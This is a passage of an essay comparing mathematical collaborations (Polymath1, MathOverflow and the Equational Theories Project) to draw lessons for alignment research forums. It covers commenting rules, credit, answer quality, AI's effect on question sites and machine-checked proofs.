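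It is hard to say whether that is good. Most private attempts at well-known open problems presumably fail too, but they leave no public record, so there is no ordinary success rate for comparison. Publication is also a crude test of success. Counting only publications leaves out the Polymath7 ideas that Siudeja used and the work of the people who examined Deolalikar's paper, which saved others a good deal of time.

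A more serious problem with learning from the successes is that failed projects may have shared the same features. Gargiulo and colleagues analysed only projects that they counted as having led to a publication. They found that occasional contributors seem to make the most active ones more productive, but this does not explain success if it was also true of the failed projects. The retrospective has a similar limitation, since most of its contributors took an active part in one project that went well. Sutherland said only that the features he listed had been sufficient in this case, not that a project must have them.

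Polymath8 and Polymath14 were also partly selected for success. Both began as ordinary blog discussions and became Polymath projects only after they had started to go well. Many other blog discussions of open problems faded after a few comments and never became numbered projects. A fairer test would compare how often the published projects, the stalled ones, and some of these forgotten discussions had a measure of progress that moved and a problem that split into parts. Much of the material is still online, so this test is possible.

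## Comment rules, hosts and progress summaries: Polymath1

Polymath1 succeeded in 2009 without the two advantages that probably helped Polymath8 most. Its main group had no record to break from week to week, and Gowers wanted people to think about one problem together instead of dividing it into separate tasks. The participants relied on commenting rules, two hosts who kept the discussion in order, and frequent summaries. Alignment forums could copy all three without first finding a problem like prime gaps, so it matters how much they contributed to Polymath1's success.

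### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

The project was about the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a version of noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. On an ordinary three-by-three board, squares are labelled by row and column, so 12 is in row 1, column 2. A line consists of the three squares obtained from a template containing at least one *x* by replacing every *x* with 1, then 2, then 3. The template 1*x* gives the top row, 11, 12 and 13, and *xx* gives one of the diagonals, 11, 22 and 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22 and 31, does not count as a line because one digit rises while the other falls, which no template can produce.

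One can fill at most six of the nine squares without completing a line. Each of the three rows needs an empty square, so seven is too many. Six works if the empty squares are 11, 23 and 32, because every row, every column and the diagonal includes at least one of them. A board with *n* dimensions follows the same rules, but its labels have *n* digits and it has 3ⁿ squares. For boards with one to six dimensions, the maximum numbers of filled squares without a line are 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450, so the share of the board falls slowly from 67 to 62 per cent. By the theorem, this share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, so filling any fixed fraction of the board, however small, makes a line unavoidable once there are enough dimensions. The same holds for boards with longer sides.

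Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved the theorem in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof, one that works directly with the squares and lines. He set a modest goal, which participants could meet either by proving the theorem for boards with sides of length three, using a strategy he outlined, or by explaining why that strategy was unlikely to work.

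### From a blog post to a proof

The experiment began as a response to Michael Nielsen, a physicist writing a book about open science. On 26 January 2009 Nielsen posted a talk in which he predicted that online tools would let scientists collaborate on a much larger scale. The next day Gowers published a blog post called "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?", in which he proposed to test this. The Polymath8 retrospective mistakenly dates that post to January 2007. Gowers and Nielsen gave the date as 27 January 2009 in an article for Nature, excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009).

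Gowers opened the mathematical discussion on 1 February with 38 short observations about the problem. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*, six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. They were a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors. Four days after the opening, Tao started a second discussion on his blog about how many squares one can fill on small boards. This grew into a separate subproject, which did have a measure of progress because its participants could keep tables of the best bounds for each board.

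On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident of a proof. In 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, or 170,000 words. *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) notes that Gowers had initially put the chance of meeting even his modest goal at "substantially less than 100%". The group instead found a proof for sides of any length, using a different strategy from the one he had outlined.

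The proof uses a method called density increment. Suppose someone has filled a certain fraction of a very large board without completing a line. The participants showed that the board must then contain a smaller board, still with many dimensions, on which the filled squares take up a noticeably larger fraction. The same argument applies to the smaller board, and then to a smaller one inside it. The fraction can never exceed 1, so the argument can be repeated only a limited number of times. If the original board has enough dimensions, the filled squares must therefore include a complete line.

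Other mathematicians could use the work almost at once. By 20 March Tim Austin had released a preprint with another proof of the theorem, and he cited Polymath1 as crucial to it. Writing up the group's own proof took closer to six months than six weeks. Every step was public but scattered over hundreds of comments, and someone had to collect and order them before an outsider could check the whole proof.

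### Rules for commenting

Gowers's first post contained twelve ground rules, which he expanded to fifteen after a few days of suggestions. He asked people to post small ideas early, and not to write anything that required them to go away and calculate on paper, because he wanted everyone to see how the others were thinking. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, a version for later projects, describes the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress", containing a real insight but small enough for other people to absorb. The insight may be that an approach runs into a particular difficulty. *General polymath rules* also recommends posting when someone else could take over.

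A comment of this kind can be very short. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University who took part in Polymath8, woke up one morning and realised that something the group was trying to construct would contradict the parity problem. He posted this, and the experts developed some formal mathematics from it. The remark was not enough for a paper, and without the project he might never have told anyone.

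Participants were also free to be wrong. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist in Budapest, embarrassed himself in Polymath8 by posting several "proofs" of a false inequality, but he did not regret it. Maynard posted several half-formed ideas, some of them "rather stupid in hindsight", and thought the useful ones probably helped more than a finished idea would have a few days later. This rule does little harm in mathematics because other people can usually find the mistake and the discussion moves on. Where people have no agreed way to show that a claim is wrong, the same freedom could leave a thread full of ideas that nobody can rule out.

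The rule against private work did not last as well. Barany (2010) studied the archived discussion in *'[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions'* and found that participants treated this rule as a guiding principle and did not follow it strictly. Their comments were also often longer than Gowers had intended. Under the later rules, one person may think deeply or run long computations away from the blog, since this may be the best way forward, especially towards the end of a project. That person should tell the others beforehand and report back, even after a failure, since someone may have a suggestion that saves effort.

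This seems a sensible retreat, because constant public discussion does not suit everyone. Kowalski wrote in the Polymath8 retrospective that following a free-for-all on a blog took a kind of concentration he often found hard to keep up for more than a few days. An announcement keeps much of the benefit of working in public, since other people learn what someone is trying and don't have to try it themselves.

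### What the hosts did

A blog displays comments in the order they arrive, which suits a conversation better than a proof. Polymath1 received more than twenty comments a day, so a promising idea could soon be far up the page. Gowers promoted numbering comments so that people could refer back to them. After long discussion and a poll, he and Tao split the work into several threads and started the numbers in each at a new multiple of 100, so that no two comments shared a number. Gowers once announced that he had solved something and would give details after his lecture, adding, "It will be comment 812 if nobody else has commented by then." By that stage, after another poll, he had also allowed people to reply directly beneath a comment.

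These conventions developed as needs arose, some of them trivial. When one participant typed "48)", the software turned the "8)" into a face wearing sunglasses. Most people could not edit their own comments, so they had to post corrections to such accidents underneath. Barany concluded more broadly that users have to keep adapting any software to their work.

After about 100 comments, Gowers or Tao would summarise the thread and turn its loose ideas into mathematical statements (Aron, 2011, *How to build the global mathematics brain*). In later projects, the custom was to open the next thread with such a summary. Tao wrote on The polymath blog (2009) that threads of more than 100 comments were hard to read, which was partly why he chose a design with wide columns. Newcomers could start with the latest summary, but might still need to read the older threads to understand the details.

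Longer arguments and background material went on a wiki that Michael Nielsen had set up and Tao announced on 12 February. After Gowers's announcement in March, visitors could read in a few sentences on the wiki's front page what the project's original aim had been, that the aim had since widened, and that the group seemed to have a proof but had not fully written it up. The later rules made this division explicit, with the wiki for settled knowledge, the research thread for new ideas, and a separate discussion thread where casual participants could get regular updates and ask questions. Anyone could write an update without waiting for the host.

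In Polymath1, however, the hosts did much of the sorting themselves. Participants had worried beforehand about how to pick out productive ideas from so many comments, but this soon became less urgent because Gowers and Tao commented so often on what looked promising. Barany thought that participants had used the wiki less than they could have in the research itself, and suggested that they would have needed it more without Gowers and Tao.

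Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, made the first statistical study of the project. They mapped the connections between 1,228 comments by 39 contributors and ranked the comments by their importance to the final proof. In *The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011), they reported that a few people wrote most of the material, but almost everyone contributed something highly influential. Gowers and Tao wrote the most comments, and theirs were among the most important. Among the other contributors, the importance of a person's contributions did not depend on academic seniority.

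Jason Dyer, the high-school teacher, could not follow all of the advanced arguments. He worked instead on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid, which he and others suspected was related to the main problem. The puzzle was not related in the way they had thought, but according to Aron, Dyer's work on it still contributed significantly to the final proof.

Cranshaw and Kittur also concluded that leadership had been important. This is plausible, but a study of one successful project cannot show how much leadership mattered, or which part of it did. Gowers and Tao organised the discussion, supplied many of its ideas and attracted people to it. Both had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Cranshaw pointed out that graduate students would not normally get to work with them. Tao thought that a project's host need not be a leading mathematician, only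 someone "willing to invest a fair amount of time and energy" in keeping the discussion coherent. That is probably true of numbering comments and opening threads, but turning 100 loose comments into correct mathematical statements requires someone who understands nearly all of them.

Hosting a project takes a lot of time and energy. Tao spent several months running the first phase of Polymath8 and shelved his main research project in the meantime. In January 2010 Gowers returned from a week in Egypt to find that the comments on a proposed project, the future Polymath5, had become unwieldy, and he had to write what he called an emergency post. A few days before leaving, in a post now in his blog's *Archive for the 'polymath' Category*, he had theorized that posting regularly and not being completely stuck would be enough to keep a project active even when no proof was in sight. Polymath5 attracted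 plenty of posts but still stalled, so a host can apparently sustain a discussion for a long time without it reaching a proof.

Even with two such energetic hosts, Polymath1 was hard to join late. Cranshaw thought that the sequence of posts hid the relationships between ideas, and that latecomers had to read too much before they could contribute. He suggested ranking comments by importance or letting people vote on them. Gowers wanted something like a giant virtual blackboard that would show how the strands of the discussion were linked. Ranking sounds easier to build, but it works only if people can tell which comments are important.

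### Which comments turn out to matter

Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, tested whether they can. They first compared the Polymath projects with four "mini-polymaths", in each of which Tao had invited people to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. These problems are difficult, but *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) points out that participants trust they can be solved without advanced knowledge. The groups solved all four within 48 hours. The mini-polymaths used the same format as the research projects, and dozens of people took part in both, so the comparison gives some idea of what changes when nobody knows whether a solution is within reach.

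In the research projects, a smaller group of people did more of the commenting. Kloumann and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more distinct leadership, but it may also be that fewer people knew enough to keep contributing. The discussions also stayed closer to the original problem. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of words a comment shared with the post that introduced the problem by the number that appeared in either. This overlap was higher in the research projects, as was the overlap with the post at the head of the current thread. Hosts restated the problem at the top of each new thread, which may have helped, but the researchers did not test this.

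The research comments were also more polite. In February 2009, a week into Polymath1, Michael Nielsen wrote that courtesy like its participants showed greatly increases the chances of success in such a collaboration. The comparison does not show whether he was right, because the mini-polymaths were less polite and all succeeded, but their problems were much easier.

The researchers then tried to predict which comments participants had marked as highlights, using each comment's text and its surroundings. Their programs did clearly better than chance, but the task was much harder than telling research comments from Olympiad ones, which the programs could do with about 90 per cent accuracy even when they ignored words about the topic. Graduate students in applied mathematics, who served as judges, did about as well as the best programs. A comment's text was a better guide than the comments before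 it or the reactions after it.

A host who sums up a thread after 100 comments has a similar task, since the outcome is still unknown. Gowers and Tao were surely better at it than graduate students from another branch of mathematics, so the study does not show that their summaries omitted important comments. It does suggest that any summary written during the work should be provisional. If the host gives the number of each comment the summary draws on, a reader who doubts the selection can check the originals. Recording why an idea failed also helps, because someone may later find a way around the problem, as Maynard did with the flawed method from 2003.

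Some judgements about a post's importance are only possible afterwards. Gargiulo and colleagues counted a post as more innovative the less it resembled earlier posts and the more later posts resembled it, which nobody can calculate when the post appears. They found no rule for predicting who the main innovators would be, and a single post by an occasional participant sometimes sent the work in a new direction. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a set of discussions from a programme inspired by Polymath, in which people have worked together on unsolved problems every year since 2016. Each post has labels for its role, such as making progress on a result, answering a question about it, or claiming a proof with a significant error. One label marks the post that started the discussion leading to the first proof, so nobody can apply it until there is a proof. A forum could use labels like these to revise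 its summaries once it is clearer which comments mattered.

Votes are an easier way to find important comments, and Tao and his colleagues tried them in the summer of 2009. Readers of the polymath blog could give a comment a thumbs up for "Useful" or a thumbs down for "Needs Work", which was supposed to mean that it contained an error or a gap. These votes were as ambiguous as karma on LessWrong. Within days Tao noticed that people were also using the thumbs to show which comments they liked, and he replaced them with a tick and a cross. One reader also complained that the votes carried little information, since nobody knew how many people had read a comment without voting.

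### Credit under a shared name

The participants published their results as D.H.J. Polymath, after the initials of the theorem. According to the later rules, this was because nobody could objectively assess how much each person had contributed. The pseudonym avoids arguments over who deserves to be an author, but it makes it harder for people to show an employer what they did. The Polymath8 participants meant to publish their retrospective under the same name, but the journal asked for their real names and affiliations.

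Pace Nielsen did not yet have tenure when he joined Polymath8, and he decided in advance that the time he spent might not count towards it. He was not sure that a tenure committee, or even his colleagues, would regard an official participant as a co-author. He was happy for D.H.J. Polymath to have all the credit, but he also considered himself a co-author of the second phase and wanted to own his part of it. Several mathematicians told him they were impressed by his "bravery", which surprised him, because he had not realised how many people were reading his comments, mistakes included. He found the experience extremely positive, but advised others to consider the time involved, the possible embarrassment and the loss of control over their work.

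Maynard, who had no permanent position at the time, wrote in the retrospective that he too had known hiring committees might give him little credit, because it is difficult to judge one person's share of such a project. He accepted this because the project was close to his earlier work and interested him so much, but he made sure to continue other research. He also risked less than most junior participants. He and Tao had agreed to publish their new methods separately before joining forces, so Maynard already had his own paper on the main idea, which gave him much more to show than someone who had only posted twenty useful comments.

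Senior mathematicians had less to fear. Harcos reported that some colleagues thought one should not put too much effort into a paper published under a pseudonym, but his work on Polymath8 got far more attention than anything else he did. In 2017 a supervisor who was reluctant to let a PhD student join a polymath project wrote on the polymath blog that two people had benefited from a project's online discussion and then published a paper with the same title as the project, leaving everyone else without credit. Tao called the case unfortunate, but replied that every comment has a public timestamp, so people can prove who had an idea first, which they often cannot do after a conversation at a workshop. In his experience, experts who followed a discussion also recognised the contributors informally. Such recognition may reassure someone whose future employers read the blog, but it would not help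 much with a committee that only counts papers.

Working in public can also disturb people who are working in private. In early 2011 Gowers suggested a line of attack on the cap-set problem, a question in combinatorics, without knowing that Michael Bateman and Nets Katz were already pursuing it. They made their ideas public before fully working them out, and Gowers guessed that they did so to show that they had got there first. They soon obtained the long-sought first improvement on an old bound, but if they had been slower, they might have lost credit for their work.

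Kittur later said in the Inverse article *Dream Teams* that assigning credit was a major obstacle to large collaborations of this kind. Michael Nielsen compared this problem with the beginnings of modern science, when Galileo sent Kepler a discovery about Saturn as an anagram so that he could claim it later without revealing it. Scientists became more open once publishing a discovery improved their chances of employment, and they took decades to settle the customs of authorship and citation. Nielsen thought blog comments and shared data might need a similar process. For now, mathematicians who need jobs have good reason to save their best ideas for papers.

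### How massive was it?

Counts of the people in Polymath1 differ. Michael Nielsen counted 23 people who made the notable contributions on the project's timeline and 27 who had commented on the mathematics by 10 March. Cranshaw and Kittur counted 39 contributors. Gargiulo and colleagues, who included everything up to July 2009, found 1,867 posts by 118 people. The most active tenth wrote about 80 per cent of the posts, as in Polymath8. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but said that the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

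This was still a very large collaboration for pure mathematics, and Gowers felt that it was to ordinary research as driving a car is to pushing one. Nielsen also argued in March 2009 that it was too early to call the project small. Six months after Linus Torvalds announced Linux, the operating system that thousands of volunteers later helped write, only 196 people were on its mailing list, and most were just watching. Wikipedia had about 150 articles after seven weeks. When Nielsen wrote, the Polymath wiki was about five weeks old and had roughly 59 pages, which he thought were better on average than those early Wikipedia articles.

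Polymath did not grow as Linux and Wikipedia did, though the comparison was reasonable at the time. Tao estimated that Polymath8, four years later, had only a dozen or two active participants, despite its famous problem and large audience. Polymath15, which began in 2018, drew posts from 57 people, fewer than half as many as Polymath1. One possible reason, which Nielsen had noticed, is that open-source projects tend to broaden their goals as they go, which gives new people something to do. He thought it would be a challenge for Polymath to do the same without losing its focus on a single problem. The next step in a proof also usually depends on the steps before it, whereas anyone can correct a Wikipedia article without knowing the rest of the encyclopaedia.

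"Open" therefore describes these projects better than "massive". A few experts did most of the work, but nobody could have known in advance that a schoolteacher with a coin puzzle would be worth inviting. Still, openness did not bring everyone into the same conversation. Gargiulo and colleagues compared the replies in five projects with simulations in which people were equally active but replied at random. Both the most active and the occasional participants replied to their own group more than in the simulations. A host who wants to benefit from strangers may therefore have to read their comments and pass the good ones on.

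## Questions small enough to answer: MathOverflow

Polymath1 depended on its hosts to notice a stranger's useful comment among hundreds. On MathOverflow, a stranger can help by answering one question, without joining a project or catching up on a long thread. Graduate students and postdocs at Berkeley started the site in September 2009, eight months after Gowers proposed Polymath. It is now part of Stack Exchange, a network of question sites that run on the same software.

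Someone who asks a question on MathOverflow may be in the middle of a proof and need to know whether every object with one property also has another. Working it out alone might take a month, while a specialist elsewhere might already know the answer. *Collaborative Problem Solving* (Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut, 2014) calls such questions "micro-problems". Most are too small to publish on their own, but they are new to the people working on them, and the solution might become one section of a paper. By September 2011, users had asked 22,531 questions on the site.

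### How the rules help results accumulate

Each page holds one question, with the answers underneath and short comments under each post. Readers' votes determine the order of the answers. An answer's author earns ten points of reputation for each upvote and fifteen if the asker accepts the answer. Users with enough reputation can edit other people's posts and vote to close questions that are vague, off-topic or too open-ended. Nobody can answer a closed question unless users vote to reopen it, usually after its author has improved it.

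Some of these rules make results easier to find. A page's title is normally the question itself, so a person with the same problem can find it with a search engine. If someone asks the question again, users can close the new version as a duplicate and link to the original. LessWrong has no such custom for essays.

It is harder to tell whether an answer is correct. An upvote, much like karma on LessWrong, can mean that an answer is correct, useful or well written. Acceptance shows only that the answer satisfied the person who asked. Comments are probably more informative than votes. An objection stays directly below the answer it concerns, and the author can then correct the answer itself. In Polymath1, by contrast, a reader might come across a mistake long before its correction.

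Other people can also correct an answer, but they seldom do. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites. On the median site, authors revised 27 per cent of answers within 30 days, while other people revised 6 per cent. Tausczik and colleagues likewise found that MathOverflow users hesitate to edit an answer that seems to belong to someone else.

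Authors can cite an answer in later work because each one has a permanent address. Tausczik and colleagues counted 66 articles and preprints that acknowledged help from the site, a small number compared with more than 22,000 questions. But an answer can also be useful by showing that an idea is not worth a paper, and nobody would acknowledge that in print.

Reputation gives people a reason to answer strangers, but it rewards only some kinds of work. Someone who uses a comment to point out a mistake earns no points. Tausczik and colleagues suggested that when a criticism inspires an improvement, the critic could receive as many points as the improvement earns. On LessWrong, comments do earn karma, as posts do.

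### How many questions get answers

*What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?* (Martin and Pease, 2013) classifies 100 questions from July 2010 and April 2011, all about group theory, which is roughly the study of symmetry. In 36, the asker wanted to know whether a statement was true, or under what conditions. Another 28 described a mathematical object and asked what was known about it, and 14 requested an example. Smaller numbers asked for a formula, a different proof of a known result or a reference. Three askers were puzzled by something, such as two sources that seemed to contradict each other, and three wanted to know why a topic was interesting or why people had approached it in a certain way. Moderators had closed the remaining two.

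Askers flagged a response as an answer for 90 of the 100 questions. Martin and Pease judged that 78 of these questions had reasonable answers, and that the other 12 had responses that were partial or helped in some way. Their success rate of 90 per cent therefore combines the askers' satisfaction with a fairly lenient judgement by the researchers. Martin, a group theorist, was well placed to judge the answers, but the two did not set out to verify every one.

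Martin and Pease thought that people on MathOverflow had become good at choosing questions that suited the site, so its high success rate partly reflects how well they chose. Polymath's participants chose problems that had defeated other mathematicians, and at most half of the projects led to a publication. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that MathOverflow works twice as well as Polymath.

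People typically offered a few facts or short steps of reasoning that they already knew, and the answers seldom looked like mathematics in a journal. Together, these contributions sometimes led to a conclusion that nobody had reached alone. In 56 per cent of the responses, people cited the literature, often for a consequence that did not appear in a paper but that an expert could easily draw from it. In 34 per cent, they gave explicit examples of groups. They also recorded things that mathematicians know but rarely publish, such as why an approach does not work or why people gave up on it. This is one way to share the kind of failures that Soares thought newcomers to alignment might need to know about.

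In 37 per cent of the discussions, someone acknowledged and corrected an error. This figure excludes questions whose answer was simply that the asker's conjecture was false. It includes only errors that people noticed, so a lower figure could have meant either better answers or less careful readers.

### How an answer improves

Tausczik and colleagues studied whether MathOverflow works by broadcasting a question until the right expert sees it, or whether people solve problems together. They took a random sample of questions and removed those that were too easy, concerned careers or teaching, or asked only for known information. The last exclusion matters when comparing the studies, because nearly a third of Martin and Pease's questions asked for a reference or for what was known. Even among the 150 harder questions that remained, only five received no answer. The median question had four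 contributors and about 300 views.

One user asked, "Is the theory of categories decidable?" A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, and a theory is decidable if some algorithm can determine which statements follow from it. A professor commented that it was not obvious how to make the question precise. Joel David Hamkins, another professor, offered two interpretations and answered both. François Dorais then stated what he thought the asker meant in precise logical terms, and the asker rewrote the question to match.

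Hamkins and Dorais argued over whether this was the right version, and eventually posted equivalent solutions at the same time. Neither could settle a more specific case the asker had also mentioned. A day later Bjorn Poonen, who knew more about the relevant mathematics, settled it by building on their answers. Nine people contributed, and much of their work went into clarifying the question.

From cases like this, the researchers identified five kinds of contribution, which they called collaborative acts. They then estimated how each one changed the score of a question's best answer during the first two days:

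| Collaborative act | Share of questions | Effect on the best answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Providing information | 91.3% | +0.35 in the same hour |
| Critiquing an answer | 45.3% | No clear effect for two hours, then +0.08 |
| Revising an answer | 42.7% | +0.51 in the same hour |
| Clarifying the question | 38.0% | −0.08 in each of the first two hours, then +0.16 |
| Extending an answer | 22.0% | +0.43 in the same hour |

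These effects are for a contribution with the highest possible rating for its size, and the average contribution was rated less than half as high. Revising or extending an existing answer was associated with at least as large a gain as supplying new information, so people did more than wait for the right expert. Critiques and clarifications helped later, if at all. Tausczik and colleagues suggest that a clarification first casts doubt on the existing answers and then prompts better ones, but they estimate that the later gain only roughly offsets the earlier losses.

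The evidence that these acts cause better answers is weak. Together, the five acts explained only 3.3 per cent of the variation in how scores changed. The scores are based on votes, which measure approval rather than correctness. A revision could also raise an answer's score without improving it, because posting or editing an answer returns the question to the top of the site's list of recent activity, where more people see it and can vote.

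The interviews are more persuasive on this point. One professor answered a question partly to learn the material, and compared his first draft to "a B minus paper". After other users commented, he rewrote it into what he considered an A minus. Without their criticism, he would not have known it needed more work.

In both studies, the researchers could read what people typed, but not what they drew on a blackboard or wrote in an email afterwards. People who answer questions online also have time to spare and do not mind being wrong in public, so they may not be typical mathematicians. The 16 people Tausczik and colleagues interviewed were all men and among the site's most active users. They could explain what makes MathOverflow work for regulars, but probably not why other people try it once and leave.

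### From one question to thousands of laws

On 17 July 2023 a MathOverflow user asked, "Is there an identity between the associative identity and the constant identity?" The question is about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The whole numbers with addition are a magma, but a magma's operation need not follow any of the usual rules of arithmetic.

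An identity, or law, is an equation that holds for all elements. The associative law is (*x* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ *z* = *x* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ *z*), so the placement of brackets doesn't matter. The constant law is *x* ⋄ *y* = *z* ⋄ *w*, so all products are equal. The constant law implies the associative law, because both sides of the associative law are products. The reverse is false, since addition is associative but 1 + 1 is not 1 + 2. The user wanted a law strictly between the two, one that follows from the constant law and implies the associative law but is equivalent to neither.

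The law (*x* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ *z* = *w* ⋄ (*u* ⋄ *v*) is an example. It means that all products of three elements are equal, wherever the brackets are. It follows from the constant law, and choosing *w* = *x*, *u* = *y* and *v* = *z* turns it into the associative law. It is stronger than the associative law because addition is associative but 1 + 1 + 1 does not equal 1 + 1 + 2.

A magma with three elements, 0, *a* and *b*, in which *a* ⋄ *a* = *b* and every other product is 0, shows that it is weaker than the constant law. In a product of three elements, the bracketed pair gives either 0 or *b*, and combining either of these with anything gives 0, so every such product is 0. But *a* ⋄ *a* is *b*, while *a* ⋄ *b* is 0. Anyone can check this in a minute or two, whether or not they trust the person who posted it.

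The natural next step is to ask the same question about other laws. The Equational Theories Project's web page lists a discussion on the social network Mastodon that began the next day, and a September 2024 blog post describing the project. Its participants set out to determine which of several thousand laws imply which others. Their paper, *Equational Theories Project* (2025), credits the MathOverflow question in a footnote.

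The larger problem was too big for one page of answers, so the work continued elsewhere, just as the race to lower Zhang's bound had moved from MathOverflow to blogs. In both cases, people needed somewhere to continue once they had an answer, and MathOverflow is not designed for that. Most questions, though, do not lead to anything so large.

### What the site leaves out

MathOverflow's rules stress clarity, precision and questions with a clear answer. Someone who wants to know which research direction is promising, or wants reactions to a half-formed theory, usually has to go elsewhere. Martin and Pease note that some users find the moderation constraining. They also saw little serious disagreement on the site and little work on new concepts or definitions, although mathematicians put considerable effort into these when they develop a new theory. Most questions extended or refined existing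 theories. There was more debate on a companion site, where users discuss how to run MathOverflow and how the discipline is developing.

The exclusions have exceptions. Users may ask about publishing, refereeing and tenure, and Martin and Pease classed about a third of their sample as fairly open-ended requests for help. People also speculate freely in their answers, with phrases such as "I may be wrong but...". The rules mainly ensure that the speculation is about a definite question.

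The site's success probably depends partly on these exclusions. Closing unanswerable questions raises the share that get answered. It also saves experts' time, because a specialist can read a precise question and see within a minute whether it is worth answering, while a debate about the future of a field could take hours.

But the rules don't explain why people agree on the answers. Martin and Pease attribute this partly to shared knowledge, perhaps at the level of a PhD in group theory, and to a common understanding that it should be possible to turn an informal argument into a rigorous proof. Alignment researchers could copy the rules without acquiring either. If someone asked on a site with these rules whether training is likely to produce the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's essay, moderators would have to close the question as too open-ended or let users vote for the answer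 they already believed.

Other questions about the same essay would do much better. One could ask where Christiano has defined influence-seeking more precisely, which published experiments are relevant to it, or whether a particular formal model of it has a counterexample. These resemble the requests for references, known facts and examples that made up nearly half of Martin and Pease's sample. Those who have planned a similar site for alignment could therefore expect it to help with part of the field's work, but the central disputes would have to continue elsewhere.

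Stack Exchange uses much the same system for subjects as different as mathematics, parenting and role-playing games, so researchers could use it to test how much the rules contribute by themselves. They could compare how often people on each site find, correct and later rely on earlier answers. If sites on less exact subjects did nearly as well as those on mathematics, alignment forums would have more to gain from the rules than we would expect from the mathematical case alone.

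### When people ask an AI instead

Mathematicians can now get answers to many such questions without asking another person. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, describes using language models to look for references, explain unfamiliar mathematics and find counterexamples. Idrissi usually asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads the argument critically. This is convenient, but the next mathematician with the same problem will not find the conversation.

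The effect is already severe on Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 969 in September 2026. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior vice-president at the company replies that people are mistaking a change in how they access knowledge for its disappearance. That is a fair defence of the existing archive, but an archive also needs new questions.

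MathOverflow may not have declined as steeply, because its questions stayed too hard for language models for longer. But it could still lose the newcomers who would have become its experts. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes Junlei Du and colleagues' study of seven Stack Exchange communities. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. Such a site can look healthy for some time because regulars write many of the answers.

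As of October 2025, MathOverflow's help page warned users that moderators would probably delete mathematics written by AI, along with any reputation earned from it, and might suspend repeat offenders. Users could have an AI polish their language if they disclosed it. One reason for the policy, that AI could not consistently answer the kind of question asked on the site, is out of date. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 AI-written papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, which include a new and theoretically faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used computations in science.

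Moderators also argued that, whatever AI can do, people who ask on MathOverflow can consult the same AI services themselves, so they presumably want a human expert's view. This is a good argument against pasting in an unchecked answer, which would add to the volunteers' work. Such answers may also be hard to recognise. Liu found that by early 2024 words typical of language models had become about 29 per cent more common, relative to comparable words, on the third of sites where people edited the fewest answers, but not on the third where they edited the most. Because Liu could not observe who had used AI, this does not show that editing keeps AI-written answers out.

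The argument is weaker when a mathematician has checked an AI's proof and is willing to defend it under their own name. The 2025 policy would probably still keep that proof off the site. The mathematician could keep it in a private chat, but other people couldn't find it there or point out mistakes, as they could on a public page with comments.

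## Contributions checked by machine: the Equational Theories Project and its successors

In Polymath and on MathOverflow, people had to find one another's mistakes, which limits how large a collaboration can become. One careful reader could still check the whole Polymath8 paper, and two hosts could keep up with the comments in Polymath1. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians usually collaborate in groups of fewer than ten people, who may already know each other. They discuss a problem, write up parts of the solution and check each other's work before referees see it. More than fifty strangers in different time zones can't do this, because they have less reason to trust one another and together produce more than anyone could check.

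A proof assistant takes over the checking. In Lean, the one used in this project, a person writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language. The software translates them into a much simpler logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, a few accepted axioms and earlier theorems. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The check is the same whether the proof came from a Fields medallist, a student or another program, so contributors have to trust the kernel but not one another. Mistakes in the kernel are rare, and independent programs can recheck the proofs.

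### Twenty-two million questions about magmas

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to find out whether a large group could do new mathematics this way. The problem grew out of the MathOverflow question about magmas and was chosen to suit the method. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so a single counterexample refutes an implication. For example, *x* = *x* ⋄ *y* implies *x* = *x* ⋄ *x*, because the first law holds for every *y*, including *y* = *x*. The reverse is false. If *x* and *y* can be 0 or 1 and *x* ⋄ *y* is the larger of the two, then *x* ⋄ *x* always equals *x*, but 0 ⋄ 1 is 1 instead of 0.

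The participants considered every law that uses the operation at most four times. There are 4,694 of these, so they had 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications to prove or refute. About 37 per cent are true.

Contributors did not have to settle each implication separately, because some follow from others. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third. Every implication also has a dual, in which each *x* ⋄ *y* becomes *y* ⋄ *x*, and the two are either both true or both false. Contributors therefore entered direct proofs of only 10,657 implications into Lean, along with 586,925 refutations, and other software worked out the rest. A single magma refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it violates, which can be thousands of implications. A computer search through all of the roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two, three or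 four elements found 524 that together refute 96 per cent of the false implications.

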